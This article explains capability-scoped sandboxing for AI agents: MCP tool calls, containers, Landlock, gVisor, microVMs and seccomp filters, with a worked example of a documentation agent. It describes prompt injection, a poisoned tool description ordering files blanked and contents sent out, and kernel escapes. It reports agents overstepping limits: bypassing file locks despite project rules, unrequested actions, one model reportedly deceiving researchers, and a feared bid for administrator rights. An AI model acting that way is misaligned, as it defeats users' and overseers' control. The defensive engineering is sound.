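# Capability-scoped sandboxes for AI agents: system call filters, network allowlists and API-scoped keys

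## Agents, tools and the limits an operating system can set

A capability-scoped sandbox is a restricted environment in which an AI agent's tools run. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions or programs such as a shell command, a file reader or a web client. The sandbox gives each tool only the files, network destinations, credentials and operating-system services that its job needs. Most of the operating-system mechanisms for confining programs this way existed long before language models. The new element is that a model chooses the next action while the program runs, based partly on text that strangers wrote.

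### From the model's request to a running process

A language model on its own only produces text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the surrounding program, the agent runtime, handles that text. The runtime assembles a prompt from the user's request, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools, and sends it to the model. If the model replies with a tool call (a structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments), the runtime parses the message, runs the tool, appends the output to its list of messages and sends the list back to the model. This loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its maximum number of steps.

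Two features of this loop matter for security. First, a process on some computer, not the model itself, opens the files and network connections, and an operating system can limit a process. Second, the user's request ends up in the same list as everything the tools have read, including files and web pages from elsewhere.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an interface standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits when it announced the current version in July. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the client is the agent's end of the connection. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers calls, describes the exchange. The client sends a `tools/list` request and receives each tool's name,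 a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. After the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the name and arguments, for example `get_weather` and "New York". The server returns text or structured data, with a flag that marks a failed call. Errors also go back to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again.

For a server on the user's own machine, Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over the subprocess's standard input and output, one message per line.

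### What the process inherits

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware and what each program can access. A process is a running program that acts with the rights of a user account. To read a file, start another program or open a connection, it must make a system call, a request that the kernel checks against those rights. Each process also has environment variables, which are short named values it normally receives from the process that started it. Developers often use them to store credentials, the passwords, tokens and keys that authenticate a caller to a service. Outgoing traffic is the data a process sends to other machines, and an ordinary desktop system lets a process send data to almost any address. Together, the files, system calls, destinations, variables and credentials available to a tool make up its execution context.

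When one process starts another, the new process normally runs under the same account, and the kernel gives it that account's access regardless of its purpose. A weather tool launched by a developer's agent can therefore read the developer's private keys and unrelated projects, though it needs none of them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes many local Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers that run with the agent's full privileges and no isolation. The protocol defines messages and roles but leaves enforcement to the application. The MCP project's security guidance recommends, but does not require, that clients launch local servers in a sandbox with minimal default privileges.

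The checks could instead go in the agent runtime. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an open-source general-purpose assistant that people run on their own machines, and three similar open-source agents. In all four, the code that controlled file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who subverts the text-processing code has a good chance of subverting the access controls too. They also point out that security advice in an agent's instruction files works only through the model, so later text can override it. A limit that the kernel enforces on the tool's process holds even if someone has persuaded the model to try to exceed it.

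### Least privilege, default denial and the word "capability"

The principle behind such limits dates from 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight design principles for secure systems. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, restate the ones that apply to agents. Under least privilege, a program holds only the rights essential to its task and loses any extra right as soon as the action that required it ends. Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object, including repeat accesses.

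Default denial puts least privilege into practice by starting a tool with no rights and adding only the ones it needs. The alternative is to allow everything except what is on a list of prohibitions. Mistakes are easier to notice under default denial, because a missing permission breaks the tool, whereas a missing prohibition leaves a hole open while the tool works normally.

Default denial takes effort to maintain. An agent's plans change as it learns new facts, and Zhang and colleagues warn that static, hand-written access policies quickly become inadequate when this happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the company's coding agent, calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since each new thing the agent has to do needs configuring. Anyone working to a tight deadline will be tempted to grant broad permissions instead.

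A capability, in this setting, is a permission for one kind of action on a named resource, such as reading files under a given directory. Linux uses the same word for the units into which its kernel divides the administrator's powers, and "Linux capability" is the safer name for those. (MCP muddies things further. A server's `capabilities` field lists the protocol features it supports, so a server that declares the `tools` capability has announced that it offers tools and has gained no permission at all.)

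### Where the harm comes from

The simplest source of harm is an agent's own mistake, with no attacker involved. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. The agent misjudged what its action would affect, and the account it ran under had permission to delete the job.

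The tool itself may also be malicious or faulty. Its code may contact a different address from the one it appears to use. Its description may contain instructions aimed at the model, which Bühler and colleagues list as tool poisoning. The supplier may add these instructions only after users trust the tool. Pirch and colleagues cite VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which in February 2026 found hundreds of malicious third-party "skills" (packaged instructions, sometimes with programs attached) for OpenClaw-style agents.

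In a prompt injection, a model follows an instruction in a file, web page or tool result as if its user had given it. This can happen even when the tools themselves have no flaws. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, attributes the problem to how models receive input: "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". A model cannot reliably tell from that sequence who wrote which part.

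Developers have made progress against injection attacks. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned recorded no successful injection in 72 scenarios run ten times each, but the researcher Johann Rehberger later reported an attack that worked in three of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate a general success rate, but they show that an agent that resists every attack in a fixed set of tests can still fail against a person who keeps looking for new ones.

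The remaining source is a model that exceeds its permissions while pursuing its task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) attributes this to authorization: users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it and can do damage while completing the stated task. The agent's behavior seems to depend heavily on the prompt's wording. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks on which Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated the authorized scope, and in 17.1% when the experimenters removed that statement.

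In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through and had a second model play the user from there, steering towards a chosen temptation. Across 900 such trials, three recent models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a ten-point scale of overreach, where 1 is the least concerning, so the typical session was fine. But the specific behaviour under test appeared in anywhere from 1% to 94% of trials, depending on the scenario. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file and found it locked. Moonshot's Kimi K3 continued to get round such locks even after a written project rule forbade it, while the OpenAI and DeepSeek models stopped entirely. The agent could get round the lock because it was able to remove it, so an effective limit has to be set where the confined process cannot change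 it.

Anthropic lists a misaligned model, one with a goal of its own, as a separate case, and wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice. More recent reporting makes that less reassuring. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI dropped a planned release after the model tried to deceive researchers and exceed the scope of its tasks in internal tests. The agent's motive matters less to sandbox configuration than one might expect, because the sandbox refuses a forbidden connection whether the agent is confused, hijacked, eager or hostile.

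The safeguards above the operating system miss many actions that it may need to block. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but Anthropic found that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's automatic alternative to these prompts, a model that reviews each risky action before it runs, allowed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions in its test set.

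### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than separately. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction in the untrusted content, collect the private data and send it to the attacker, using only tools that work as intended. Removing any one of the three blocks this route to theft.

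Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by closing the outgoing channel. They cannot do that for combinations of tools that users assemble themselves, and Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources. He also has little faith in filters that advertise a 95% detection rate, which is too low for web security because an attacker can always rephrase and try again.

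The trifecta is a rule about theft. An agent with no network access at all can still delete a year's work.

### An agent that documents a codebase

Bühler and colleagues motivate AgentBound, their access-control system for MCP servers, with an example small enough to follow through every kind of limit. A user asks an agent to document a code repository and tells it where the source directory is. The agent has a file tool for reading and writing files, and a web-fetch tool for looking up pages about a programming interface the code uses. It reads the code, fetches some pages, writes a README file and reports back.

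In their version, the user approves read access to the code, write access to the README, and access to one web address. All other access is denied by default.

| Tool | What it needs | What the sandbox should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| File tool | Read access to the source directory; write access to the README | Changes to the source code; files outside the directory; all network access; credentials and other environment variables; starting other programs |
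| Web-fetch tool | Outgoing connections to the site that documents the interface | Every other destination; the user's files; credentials and other environment variables; starting other programs |

If the code is confidential, this harmless-looking agent has the whole trifecta. The file tool supplies private data, and the web-fetch tool supplies both untrusted content and a way to send data out. Neither tool has all three, but the model can copy text from a file into a web request. Cutting off the file tool's network access is still worthwhile because it stops that tool from leaking anything by itself, but the restriction on where the web-fetch tool may connect has to block the path through the model.

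Bühler and colleagues test the set-up against a poisoned tool description with instructions to blank each file after reading it and report the contents to an outside address. The agent can do neither, because the file tool cannot write to the source code and the web-fetch tool cannot reach the address. However, a misleading page on the permitted documentation site could still lead the agent to put false information in the README, since its permissions allow it to fetch the page and write to that file. Bühler and colleagues count this kind of misuse among the things that access control cannot prevent.

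## Containers and virtual machines as the outer boundary

The documentation agent's file tool needs one source directory and one README, so its sandbox has to block access to the rest of the developer's computer. On Linux, the usual way to do this is a container, a group of ordinary processes to which the kernel gives a separate view of files, network and users. A virtual machine isolates the tool further by giving it its own kernel. Engineers disagree about which of the two an agent's tools need, largely because they differ in how far they trust the kernel that a container shares with the rest of the machine.

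### What a container runtime does before the tool starts

Bhardwaj, who works on agent infrastructure at OpenAI, begins *From fork() to Fleet* (2026) with the simplest way to run a tool. A server receives the model's tool call, creates a new process with the system call `fork`, and uses `exec` to replace that process's program with the requested tool. The tool runs at full speed but has no boundary. It can make any system call, and if it starts copies of itself in a loop, it can halt every other tool on the machine. A container runtime, such as the one inside Docker, sets up a boundary before the final `exec`.

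First the runtime puts the process into new namespaces. A namespace is a private version of one of the kernel's lists, such as the list of running processes. In a new process namespace, the container's processes are numbered from 1, while the host lists them under its own numbers. A tool in the container cannot refer to the developer's editor or browser, so it cannot stop them or inspect their memory. A new network namespace has no connection to the outside until the runtime adds one. Other namespaces cover messages between processes, the machine's name and the numbering of user accounts. Separate user numbering allows a process to be the administrator inside the container and an ordinary user outside it.

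The runtime next builds the container's directory tree from its image, which holds the tool's program and the libraries it uses. It then attaches chosen files and directories from the host, each either read-only or writable. These attachments are called bind mounts. This step is probably the most useful one for someone running an agent on a personal computer, because the developer's private keys and other projects have no path inside the container, so a model manipulated into trying to read them can't open them.

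The runtime then removes Linux capabilities, which are separate permissions for actions such as reconfiguring network interfaces, ignoring file permissions and loading code into the kernel. A tool that reads text files needs none of them. The runtime can also set a flag called `no_new_privs`, which prevents the tool from regaining such powers by running a program marked to start with administrator rights.

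On many systems, any process can create a user namespace, inside which it holds every Linux capability. Those capabilities apply only to things the new namespace owns, but they let the process call parts of the kernel that an ordinary program cannot reach, and any of that code may contain a flaw. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the kernel's guide to one of its access-control features, warns that restricting only Linux capabilities or only namespaces leaves this path open, so a sandbox has to restrict both.

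Control groups, or cgroups, cap the CPU time and memory that a container's processes can use together. The runtime can also cap the number of processes, so a tool that keeps copying itself soon hits the limit and the rest of the machine keeps running. Cgroups don't prevent data theft, which takes very little CPU or memory.

The runtime starts the tool's program only at this point, under a chosen account and with a fresh set of environment variables. The program therefore doesn't receive passwords and tokens from the developer's own variables unless someone deliberately passes them in.

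### Mounts for the documentation agent

With Docker's standard options, a container for the file tool could look like this:

```
docker run -i --rm \
  --network none \
  --mount type=bind,src=/home/ana/project/src,dst=/work/src,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/home/ana/project/README.md,dst=/work/README.md \
  --read-only \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 512m --pids-limit 64 \
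  file-tool
```

The two `--mount` lines implement the policy the user approved. The source directory appears at `/work/src`, and the kernel blocks every write there, including changes to a file's permissions or dates. The README is the only host file the tool can change, and `--read-only` protects the image's own files as well. The `-i` option keeps standard input open for the agent's messages, so the tool can work without a network.

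Mounting the README as a single file causes two practical problems. The file has to exist before the container starts, because Docker cannot mount a file that is not there. Some programs also save a file by writing a temporary copy and renaming it over the original, which fails when the original is itself a mount. Making the whole project writable and mounting the source read-only on top of it avoids both problems and still protects the source, since the more specific mount takes precedence. But it also exposes build scripts and version-control hooks to changes, and the developer's own programs later run these outside the container with the developer's full rights. A writable directory can therefore be a way out of any kind of sandbox.

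The web-fetch tool runs in a separate container that has network access but no host mounts. The container's network namespace can turn that access on or off, but limiting it to the one documentation site requires a network allowlist.

Neither container stops its tool from starting other programs, but if the image holds only the tool, there is little else for it to start. A system call filter can block the attempt.

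### Landlock: limits without administrator rights

Setting up a container usually involves administrator rights. Docker's common installation runs a background service as the administrator, and anyone who can send it commands can gain the same rights. Rootless Docker avoids this but first needs user namespaces and some configuration, as Wang and Zheng note in *Sandlock* (2026), a paper presenting a sandbox for agents on developers' machines. They add that developers often cannot use administrator rights freely.

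Landlock is a Linux feature that lets any process restrict itself. The agent's runtime starts a new process for the tool. Before loading the tool's program, this process gives the kernel a list of the kinds of action it wants restricted, such as writing to files or connecting over TCP, the protocol beneath most web traffic. The kernel will refuse every kind of action on the list unless a rule permits it. It will still allow kinds that aren't listed, except moving files between directories. The process then adds its rules, each of which permits certain actions on a directory, a file or a port. Finally, it sets `no_new_privs` and applies the restrictions to itself. After that, the process and anything it starts can add restrictions but not remove them.

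An agent's tool needs that permanence, but the rules behave differently from mounts. Within one set of rules, the kernel allows an action if any rule along the file's path permits it. A rule that makes the project writable therefore also makes the source directory inside it writable, even if a second rule grants that directory only read access. Salaün recommends granting rights as far down the directory tree as possible, for instance a read-only `~/doc` beside a writable `~/tmp`, with no rule on the home directory above them. The documentation agent would then have one rule for reading the source directory and another for writing to the README.

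A process that restricts itself with Landlock can still use files it opened beforehand. Landlock cannot yet block requests for a file's size and dates, so a tool that tries the right path can detect that a private key exists, though it cannot read the key. Landlock also cannot block changes to a file's permissions, but the read-only mount above does.

The larger difficulty is that Landlock's coverage depends on the kernel, because its restrictions were added in stages. Each kernel reports a Landlock version number, and a program can use only the restrictions that version supports.

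| Landlock version | What it added | Why it matters for a tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules for reading, writing, creating, deleting and executing files | Covers most of the file tool's policy |
| 2 | Permission to move files between directories | Version 1 always refuses such moves, which breaks some programs |
| 3 | Rules for truncating files | Before this, a tool without write access could still empty a file |
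| 4 | Rules for TCP ports | First control over the network |
| 5 | Rules for commands to devices | Limits access to hardware through device files |
| 6 | Barriers against signalling outside processes and connecting to certain local sockets | The tool can no longer stop the developer's other programs |
| 9 | Rules for local sockets that have a file name | Many background services listen on these |
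| 10 | Rules for UDP ports | Before this, a tool with no TCP access could still send data over UDP |
| 12 | Rules for Linux capabilities and namespaces | Closes the path through user namespaces |

Bühler and colleagues' poisoned tool description includes an instruction to blank the source files. A Landlock policy that granted only read access would not have prevented this on a kernel with version 1 or 2, but version 3 can. Version 9 matters on almost any developer's machine because the program that keeps SSH keys unlocked listens on a named socket. A tool that cannot read a key may still be able to get something signed with it through that socket.

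The network rules are limited even in the newest version. They filter by port, so allowing the web-fetch tool to use port 443 for encrypted web traffic would let it reach that port on any server. They don't cover protocols other than TCP and UDP.

Programs differ in what they do on an old kernel. Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, in which a program applies whatever restrictions it can. If the kernel has no Landlock at all, the example code in the guide prints a message and continues unprotected. This is sensible for a trustworthy program, such as a document viewer, that uses Landlock for some protection against its own bugs. It is a poor default for running code that nobody has reviewed, because the user may think restrictions are in place when they are not. Wang and Zheng's sandbox instead requires Landlock version 6, which came with Linux 6.12, and will not start on anything older.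 Their test machine ran Linux 6.18, which supports version 7. So even a fairly recent kernel can lack the rules for UDP and named sockets, and something else, usually a system call filter, has to restrict them.

A process inside a container can also apply Landlock, and the tool can then do only what both the container and Landlock allow. But container images often use an overlay filesystem, which presents several directories as one merged tree. Landlock treats the merged tree and the directories it combines as unrelated, so a rule on one has no effect on the other.

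### One kernel under every container

Namespaces, mounts, cgroups and Landlock rules are records in the kernel's memory. The tool's process still makes its system calls to that kernel, as every other program on the machine does.

Bhardwaj distinguishes between gaining administrator access and exploiting the kernel. An attacker with administrator access can read keys and secrets, but the attacker's code still runs as an ordinary program, which the processor stops from accessing the kernel directly. With a kernel exploit, the attacker's code runs as the kernel itself, so it can read the memory of every process and is no longer restricted by the records that define the container. On a cloud server shared by many customers, one successful kernel exploit exposes all of them.

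Kernels have a large attack surface. Pirch and colleagues observe that most are written in C or C++, where a programming mistake can let an attacker overwrite memory. A system call filter reduces the exposure by refusing calls that a tool does not need. Bhardwaj thinks filters suit agents poorly because nobody can predict which calls an open-ended agent will need, so users have to wait while an operator loosens the filter. This objection is much stronger for an agent that can run whatever shell commands it chooses than for a file tool that does the same few things every time.

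### gVisor

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the tool and the host kernel. The Sentry is an ordinary program written in Go, which rules out many of the memory errors possible in C. gVisor intercepts the tool's system calls and the Sentry carries them out, keeping its own record of the tool's processes and memory. The Sentry makes a much narrower set of requests to the host kernel. A companion program called the Gofer handles access to files.

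An attacker who exploits a flaw in the Sentry therefore controls only an ordinary program. To reach the host, the attacker must exploit another flaw through the few requests the Sentry can still make to it. Bhardwaj accepts that this makes an attack harder but expects models to get better at chaining flaws.

The drawbacks are mostly in compatibility and speed. The Sentry has to reproduce the behaviour of a very large kernel interface, and Wang and Zheng say that this causes problems for build tools with subtle dependencies on system calls. Every intercepted call also takes longer. The delay would hardly affect the documentation agent's file tool, but it might matter for an agent that compiles a large project all day.

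### MicroVMs and Firecracker

A virtual machine relies on the processor to enforce the boundary. Modern processors can run a guest kernel in a separate mode that gives it full control over the guest and none over the host. The tool can become administrator in the guest, or even take over the guest's kernel, and still be inside the virtual machine.

The virtual machine monitor, a program on the host, prepares the guest's memory, kernel and disk image, then calls KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that manages virtual machines, to run the guest. The guest has a virtual disk and network card. When it uses either one, the processor stops running the guest, and code on the host does the actual reading or sending before the guest resumes.

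The remaining risk is in that code on the host. QEMU, for years the standard monitor, is written in C and supports many processor types and devices. According to Bhardwaj, many past escapes attacked its devices. Bhardwaj was on the Google team that wrote crosvm, a smaller monitor in the memory-safe language Rust, to run Linux on Chromebooks. Crosvm confines each device separately, so an attacker who breaks the code that handles the disk does not get access to the network, or vice versa. Amazon built Firecracker from crosvm, announced it in 2018 and uses it for its serverless computing service.

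The "micro" in microVM refers to these newer monitors, which have few devices and start quickly. The guest can still be a complete Linux system. An agent can therefore install and run almost anything in it, which is much of the reason to use microVMs for agents.

Escapes remain possible through flaws in KVM or in the device code, and Bhardwaj says they have happened and expects more as models improve. The costs are easier to observe:

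- Switching between guest and host is slow, so work that uses devices constantly loses speed.
- A guest kernel holds on to memory it has finished with. The host has to ask for it back through a special driver in the guest and wait.
- Graphics processors are awkward to share. A host can hand a whole one to a single guest, but splitting it between guests requires support from the hardware and its driver.
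- Somebody has to maintain a guest kernel and disk image, and usually a small server inside the guest that receives the agent's commands.

The host can share a directory with the guest, but then many file operations cause a switch to the host. Bhardwaj prefers to give the guest a virtual disk, which it can manage with its own caches. For the documentation agent, that would mean copying the source onto the disk beforehand and copying the README back afterwards. This is more work than a bind mount, but it prevents the agent's mistakes from affecting the original files.

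Start-up delay is the drawback that users notice first, but operators can hide much of it by keeping a pool of guests ready or by restoring a prepared guest from a saved copy of its memory. Bhardwaj says restoring a guest this way can take milliseconds, but doesn't give the hardware or the size of the guest.

### Finer policy or stronger isolation

Bhardwaj advises anyone founding a company in this area to use microVMs from the start. Anecdotally, teams try containers, then gVisor, then sandboxes based on a browser's JavaScript engine, before discovering that their agents need a secure, complete Linux machine. The implicit argument is that engineers can usually work around slow performance, but a company that leaks its customers' data may never regain their trust.

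Wang and Zheng design for a developer's machine, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute next to the developer's keys and source code, and a delay before each command is annoying. They want a sandbox that needs no administrator rights and can distinguish one directory, web address or command from another. They trust the host kernel and explicitly exclude kernel flaws from their threat model. For hostile code on a machine shared by several customers, they write that "a microVM remains the right answer". They also concede that cgroups are stronger than their own resource limits against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

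The two sides agree about the cloud, though each recommends the kind of sandbox it builds, and neither gives data on how often real agents attack a kernel. They leave open which boundary to use on a developer's laptop, where different sources of harm in the threat model call for different boundaries.

Neither a microVM nor a Landlock rule would have prevented the mistaken attempt to delete a cluster job, because the agent's account had permission to delete it. A read-only mount and a network restriction defeat the poisoned tool description, but a microVM with the whole project writable and an open network connection does not, because the attack doesn't target the kernel. Most prompt injection and overeager behaviour also does its damage within the permissions that someone granted. For these cases Wang and Zheng are right that finer policy does more, and strong isolation with badly chosen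 permissions can give a false sense of security.

A malicious third-party skill can include a program written to exploit the kernel. If the exploit succeeds, finer-grained policies fail completely because the kernel enforces them. On a laptop, the attacker could then take the developer's keys, which may give access to an entire company's systems. A project can reasonably exclude kernel flaws from its threat model, but doing so does not reduce the harm they can cause.

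Models have weakened the old argument that such attacks are rare because finding a new kernel flaw takes an expert weeks or months and nobody would use one against an ordinary developer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that those two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against such use.

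This was an attack on a network, so it doesn't show how often a model would escape from a container or a microVM. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tests a more relevant skill, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of the evaluation's individual challenges of this kind, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. A well-configured microVM is presumably closer to a hardened target than a default container is. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level. A model can reach that level by producing working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention.

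Better attackers threaten every boundary here, including gVisor and KVM, but not equally. A container relies on all of the kernel interface that its filter leaves open, while a microVM relies on KVM and a handful of device programs, each confined separately and some written in a memory-safe language. If flaws become easy to find, the microVM loses less because it exposes less code. An agent also no longer needs a malicious author to become an attacker. Bhardwaj worries that an overzealous model might try to gain administrator rights to help it finish a task, and a model with the skills AISI measured could get further in that attempt than its predecessors.

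On present evidence, a developer whose agent runs familiar tools on the developer's own code gains most from carefully chosen mounts, a restricted network and few credentials. A microVM is worth the trouble when the agent downloads and runs strangers' code, or when the machine holds other people's data. AISI also matches its own isolation to the risk. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* offers containers for getting started and full virtual machines for high-risk evaluations, some of which deliberately test whether an agent can escape. In each case, the program that directs the evaluation runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it.

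The two approaches can also be combined, as long as the host enforces the important limits. A Landlock rule inside a guest depends on the guest's kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel can ignore it. If the host attaches the source code as a read-only disk and gives the guest no network card, those limits hold even after such an attack, because code outside the guest enforces them.

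## System call filters

A tool inside a container can still make several hundred different system calls to the host's kernel, and most tools need only a fraction of them. With the Linux feature seccomp (short for "secure computing"), a process gives the kernel a small program called a filter, which the kernel runs before every later system call to decide whether to allow the call. For an agent's tools, a filter mainly reduces the amount of kernel code that a hostile program can attack. It can also block whole types of network socket, including the UDP and local sockets that older versions of Landlock leave open.

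### How a process restricts itself

*seccomp(2)*, the Linux manual page, describes two modes for restricting system calls. In strict mode, a thread can read and write files it has already opened, return from a signal handler and exit. The kernel kills it if it makes any other system call. This is enough for a program that only does arithmetic, but for very little else. Filter mode lets the process choose which system calls to allow.

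A process must set `no_new_privs`, the flag that stops a tool from regaining administrator rights, before loading a filter, unless it already holds the Linux capability for system administration. This requirement protects privileged programs from malicious filters, because a filter can make a call appear to succeed without running it. If an ordinary user could impose such a filter on a program that starts with administrator rights, the program might try to give up those rights, receive a false report of success and keep running with them.

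The process then passes its filter to the kernel as a list of instructions for the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), a simple language designed for selecting network packets. The kernel rejects filters that are invalid or longer than 4,096 instructions. Writing these instructions by hand is tedious, so the manual suggests generating them with the libseccomp library.

From then on, the kernel runs the filter each time the thread makes a system call. The filter's input is always the same small record:

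- the number of the call (on a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, `write` is 1 and `execve`, which starts a program, is 59);
- a code for the processor architecture;
- the address of the instruction that made the call;
- up to six arguments, each as a 64-bit number.

The filter returns one of eight verdicts. The manual ranks them, and the table keeps its order, with the highest-ranking verdict first.

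| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Kill process | Ends the whole process without running the call |
| Kill thread | Ends the calling thread only, which can leave the rest of the program in a corrupt state |
| Trap | Skips the call and sends the thread a signal that the program can handle |
| Error | Skips the call and returns an error number chosen by the filter |
| Notify | Pauses the call and asks a separate supervisor process |
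| Trace | Hands the call to an attached debugger, or returns an error if there is none |
| Log | Runs the call and records it |
| Allow | Runs the call |

A thread can have several filters. The kernel runs all of them, newest first, and applies the highest-precedence action that any of them returns. A new filter can therefore add restrictions but cannot remove existing ones. For example, Docker can apply a general filter to a container, and the tool inside can add a stricter one.

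Child processes inherit their parent's filters, and the filters stay in place when a process loads a different program. Without this rule, a tool could escape its filter by starting a copy of itself. The rule is also convenient for agents that run shell commands, since one command such as `make` can start dozens of compilers and scripts, which all run under the same filter with no extra configuration. But a new filter applies only to the thread that loads it, so a program that already has several threads must have the kernel extend the filter to all of them.

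The manual includes a short program that installs a filter to block one chosen system call, then runs a command such as `whoami`, which prints the user's name. If the filter blocks `write`, `whoami` runs but prints nothing. If it blocks `preadv`, which `whoami` never calls, the name appears as usual. If it blocks `execve`, `whoami` never starts, because the program needs `execve` to start it.

### Docker's default profile

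Docker applies a seccomp filter by default, so many people who run containers have one without having chosen it. According to Docker's documentation, this default profile disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls. The documentation fairly describes it as "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility".

Docker's default seccomp profile, *profiles/seccomp/default.json*, is a text file that Docker's runtime turns into BPF instructions. Its first setting is the default action, which returns error 1, "operation not permitted". The profile then allows a long list of calls unconditionally. These include the obvious ones for reading files, writing files and allocating memory, but also `connect`, `listen` and `execve`.

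More interesting are the entries that depend on an argument. Before a change in 2026, the entry for `socket`, the call that creates a network socket, amounted to this:

```
{
  "names": ["socket"],
  "args": [ { "index": 0, "op": "SCMP_CMP_NE", "value": 40 } ],
  "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW"
}
```

Argument 0 of `socket` is a number that specifies the address type. The rule allows the call unless that number is 40, the code for sockets that connect a virtual machine to its host.

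The entry for `clone`, which creates processes and threads, contains the odd-looking number 2114060288. A reply in *Seccomp profile*, a thread on Docker's forum about an earlier value of the same number, explains how to read it. The first argument of `clone` is a set of flags, one per binary digit, and the number is a mask that picks out some of them. In hexadecimal it is 7E020000, the sum of the seven flags that request new namespaces. Docker allows the call only if

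flags AND 7E020000 = 0,

that is, if the process requests none of the seven. A program in the container can start as many ordinary processes as its other limits permit, but it cannot gain Linux capabilities through a new user namespace. The kernel already demands administrator rights for the other six kinds of namespace. For user namespaces, the filter may be the only barrier.

Other entries depend on the container's Linux capabilities. If an operator grants the system administration capability, the profile also permits 23 calls, including `mount` and `bpf`. The file tool's container drops every Linux capability, so none of these entries apply to it. Much of the profile duplicates checks that the kernel already makes and serves there as a backup in case those checks have a flaw.

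Docker publishes a reason for each notable call it blocks. It blocks calls to the kernel's key store because the store has no namespaces, so a container might reach keys belonging to the host. Docker blocks `open_by_handle_at` because that call caused an old container breakout. It also blocks the three calls of `io_uring`, a fast interface for queuing file and network operations, because attackers can use flaws in it to break out of containers.

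Docker's default profile allows far more system calls than the documentation agent's file tool needs. The tool reads some files and writes one, but the profile leaves it more than 250 calls, including several for networking, which it does not use. Docker has to support nearly every program that people run in containers, so its profile blocks only the calls that hardly any program uses.

### Allowlists, denylists and broken programs

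Docker's profile is an allowlist, although people usually describe it by what it blocks. A denylist can be much shorter because it lists only what to block and allows everything else. In May 2026, after researchers disclosed a flaw in the kernel's cryptography interface, Emily (2026) posted a single rule to the Openwall project's security mailing list that blocks `socket` and `socketpair` calls when the address family is 38, the code for that interface.

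The manual still strongly recommends allowlists. Somebody has to update a denylist whenever Linux gains a dangerous call or an existing call gains a dangerous option. A denylist can also miss a value that the kernel treats as equivalent to a forbidden one. For example, some calls use only the lower half of a 64-bit argument, but the filter receives the whole number. Two different numbers can then have the same effect, and a rule that checks for only one will miss the other.

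A system call's number alone doesn't identify it, because a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor also runs 32-bit programs, which use different call numbers. Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* names the failure to check the architecture code as the biggest pitfall in writing filters. Even that check is not quite enough, because a third convention, x32, has the same architecture code as ordinary 64-bit programs and differs only by one bit in the call number.

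Allowlists fail in the opposite direction, by blocking system calls that legitimate programs need. Programs usually make system calls through functions in the C library, and a new version of the library may use different calls. In version 2.26 of glibc, the most common C library on Linux, the function `open` switched from the system call `open` to `openat`. An allowlist that included only `open` would stop an unchanged program from opening files after a routine glibc update.

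The worst case for Docker was `clone3`, a newer version of `clone`. A new release of glibc began to try `clone3` first when a program started a thread, and fell back to `clone` if the kernel returned the error for "no such call". Docker's profile didn't mention `clone3`, so the call returned "operation not permitted" instead. glibc treated that error as fatal, and programs in containers could not start threads. *Add support for "clone3" syscall in default policy* (Gravi and Berrangé, 2021) describes the repair. The profile now returns "no such call" for `clone3`, so glibc falls back to `clone`, whose flags the mask can check. Docker could not apply the same mask to `clone3` because that call keeps its flags in a block of memory that a filter cannot read.

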